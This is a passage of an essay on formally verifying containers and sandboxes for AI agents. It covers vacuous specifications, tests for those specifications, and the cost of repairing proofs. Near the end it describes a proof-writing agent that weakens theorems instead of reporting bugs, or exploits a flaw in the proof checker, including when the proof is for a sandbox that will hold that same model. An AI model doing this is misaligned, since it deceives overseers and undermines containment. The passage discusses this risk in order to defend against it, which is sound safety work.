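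Proving a simpler property of the existing Linux kernel, such as memory safety, could still make containers safer. *Is memory-safe Linux within reach?* (2025) classifies 81% of the kernel vulnerabilities disclosed up to that point in 2025 as memory corruption. It proposes compiling as much of the kernel as possible with Fil-C, which stops a program when it makes a memory error. This approach requires no proof, but it wouldn't have helped against Copy Fail, which was a logic flaw.

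Developers can also verify the most exposed pieces one at a time. Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in formal methods, rewrote one of the Linux kernel's parsers in Rust and proved in Lean that no input leads to undefined behaviour, in which a program may do anything. The theorem does not rule out the parser failing in a controlled way or running forever. The company acknowledges that much of the result already follows from Rust's rules, but a machine has now checked it.

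### Proofs about the wrong thing

A theorem of the form H ⇒ P is called vacuous when H is impossible, because it is then true whatever P is. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test in which researchers asked a model to formalise a deliberately wrong step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45. The model made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

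The same mistake could make a containment proof useless. Suppose a specification covers agents that have no network connection and send all their traffic through a proxy. If the link to the proxy counts as a network connection in the formal model, no agent meets both conditions. The theorem would then be true even if the proxy forwarded everything.

A specification can also fail to match the software people run. When researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, it largely reproduced the specification from a paper on the protocol etcd uses. The result passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. On the researchers' benchmark, leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real system.

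In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of the formal mathematical statements an agent wrote compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If all the faithful statements compiled, about a third of those that compiled meant something else. Using a second model as a judge is only a partial remedy, since such judges missed a quarter of the failures in a separate study of software specifications.

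Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells the expertise they recommend, but their examples are specific and their argument is sound. They welcome the use of AI to find bugs. The head of Claude Code reported that Opus 5.5 formalised the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and produced 16 sets of changes to fix bugs. Tolmach and Klaus write that those bugs were real, but that a proof about Claude's own reading of the code would not show that the toolkit is correct.

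These failure rates apply less directly to the autumn's largest projects. Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests and worked on the compiled code, so Claude did not have to infer each library's purpose. For Signal, experts chose the properties. However, "the program does not crash" is easy to specify partly because it guarantees so little. A rule that a package service may forward only genuine package requests would do far more for containment, but someone would have to define "genuine".

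### Testing a specification

People can test specifications as well as read them. Researchers have had ways to detect vacuous ones since 2001, and commercial model checkers now include such tests as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a simple test for a proof of H ⇒ P, in which a tool replaces P with an arbitrary statement Q and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on P, and the most likely reason is that H contradicts itself.

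The researchers added this test after someone reviewing a proof noticed that the theorem, which was about a mathematical function, had contradictory conditions even though it had passed a check of its meaning. For Rust code, *KaPilot* (2026) uses Kani's reports of whether any input can reach a given check. If a function's specification requires something impossible, no input reaches the check and the tool can reject the specification.

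A specification may pass these tests and still leave something out, as the PocketFlow specification with the empty list of tool calls did. *FCP* (2026) therefore treats separately the question of whether a consistent, verified specification matches the meaning of the original request. One way to investigate this is to break the program on purpose. Schock reports that DeepMind put two previously repaired bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and its system proved the altered version unsafe each time. The specification therefore excluded at least those two mistakes. IronFleet failed a similar test in 2017, when its proof still passed after researchers had disabled a safeguard.

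Running the system can also check behavior that the proof doesn't guarantee. xv6's main theorem only limits what may appear on the screen, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by starting xv6, typing a command and seeing the expected answer.

Reading the theorem statements and the processor model carefully is practical for a boundary that many people share. Leip argues that the statements are much smaller than the proofs, and that people can check the processor model once and reuse it for many programs. Benjamin Pierce spent a week on seL4's main correctness theorem, which would be a reasonable amount of time for a hypervisor that protects thousands of machines.

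Keles doubts that such review can keep up. Readers used to trust claims about systems such as seL4 because verification was slow, the people doing it had reputations to protect, and other researchers examined and built on the work. Keles guesses that AI has produced perhaps ten times as much software but a thousand times as much "formally verified" software. He wants people to stop using that phrase and instead name the properties they proved and everything they trusted without proof. This objection is strongest for the many small projects that nobody else will examine. A few widely used hypervisors could still get the kind of scrutiny seL4 received.

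Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken a theorem instead of reporting a bug. Such an agent might also exploit a flaw in the proof checker. Keles notes that people now consider this possibility when they discuss a new Lean proof, and that a separate tool for validating such proofs is becoming standard.

The danger is greater if a model writes the proof for a sandbox that will later contain that model. The proof checker would then be part of the attack surface, because the model supplies the proof it checks. An operator can reduce the risk by using more than one checker. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, so a flaw in one checker would not be enough for a false theorem to pass both. People would still have to write or review the specification.

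### Keeping proved software in use

A proof about compiled code applies to one exact binary. If developers change a line or use a newer compiler, the instructions change and they have to repair the proof. The repair work used to be a strong reason not to start such a proof, since repairing seL4's proof after one small change took about a person-year.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has reversed this economic argument, because when agents write code quickly, machine checking catches their mistakes and makes the whole process more productive. The paper bases this on one project, in which the researchers recorded costs and errors as they went. A sandbox with many developers and users may be harder to keep verified.

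If AI shortened proof repair by as much as the raw comparison between seL4 and xv6 suggests, a person-year of work would take about ten days. That is fast enough for planned improvements but too slow for an emergency like Copy Fail, which had a public exploit within a day of its disclosure. An operator would have to choose between a patched version whose proof is unfinished and a proved version with a known flaw that the proof doesn't cover. Operators would face this choice less often if the system were built from small, separate components, because a patch to one would leave the others' proofs intact.

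Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program written in Rocq and automatically generates the specification that any valid translation into Lean must satisfy. A similar method might one day let developers replace old C code and prove that the new version behaves the same way. The new version would keep the features people depend on, but also any logic flaw in the old behaviour. Developers would still need a separate security property to expose such a flaw.

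Even good proofs don't guarantee that anyone will use the verified system. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists lack of adoption as a barrier, alongside missing tools and high costs. AI mainly helps with the tools and the costs. SeKVM, a verified version of KVM, has had its proofs since 2021, but Firecracker's users still normally run the unverified version.

Adoption may be easier for an AI laboratory than for the software industry. A laboratory can choose the machines its agents run on and leave out devices the agents don't need, without waiting for every Linux user to change. Amazon could turn on its Nitro Isolation Engine for every customer on Graviton5 because it controls both the processor and the hypervisor. Laboratories that rent their computers would depend on the cloud company to provide a verified boundary, and would need to see exactly which parts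 its proofs cover.
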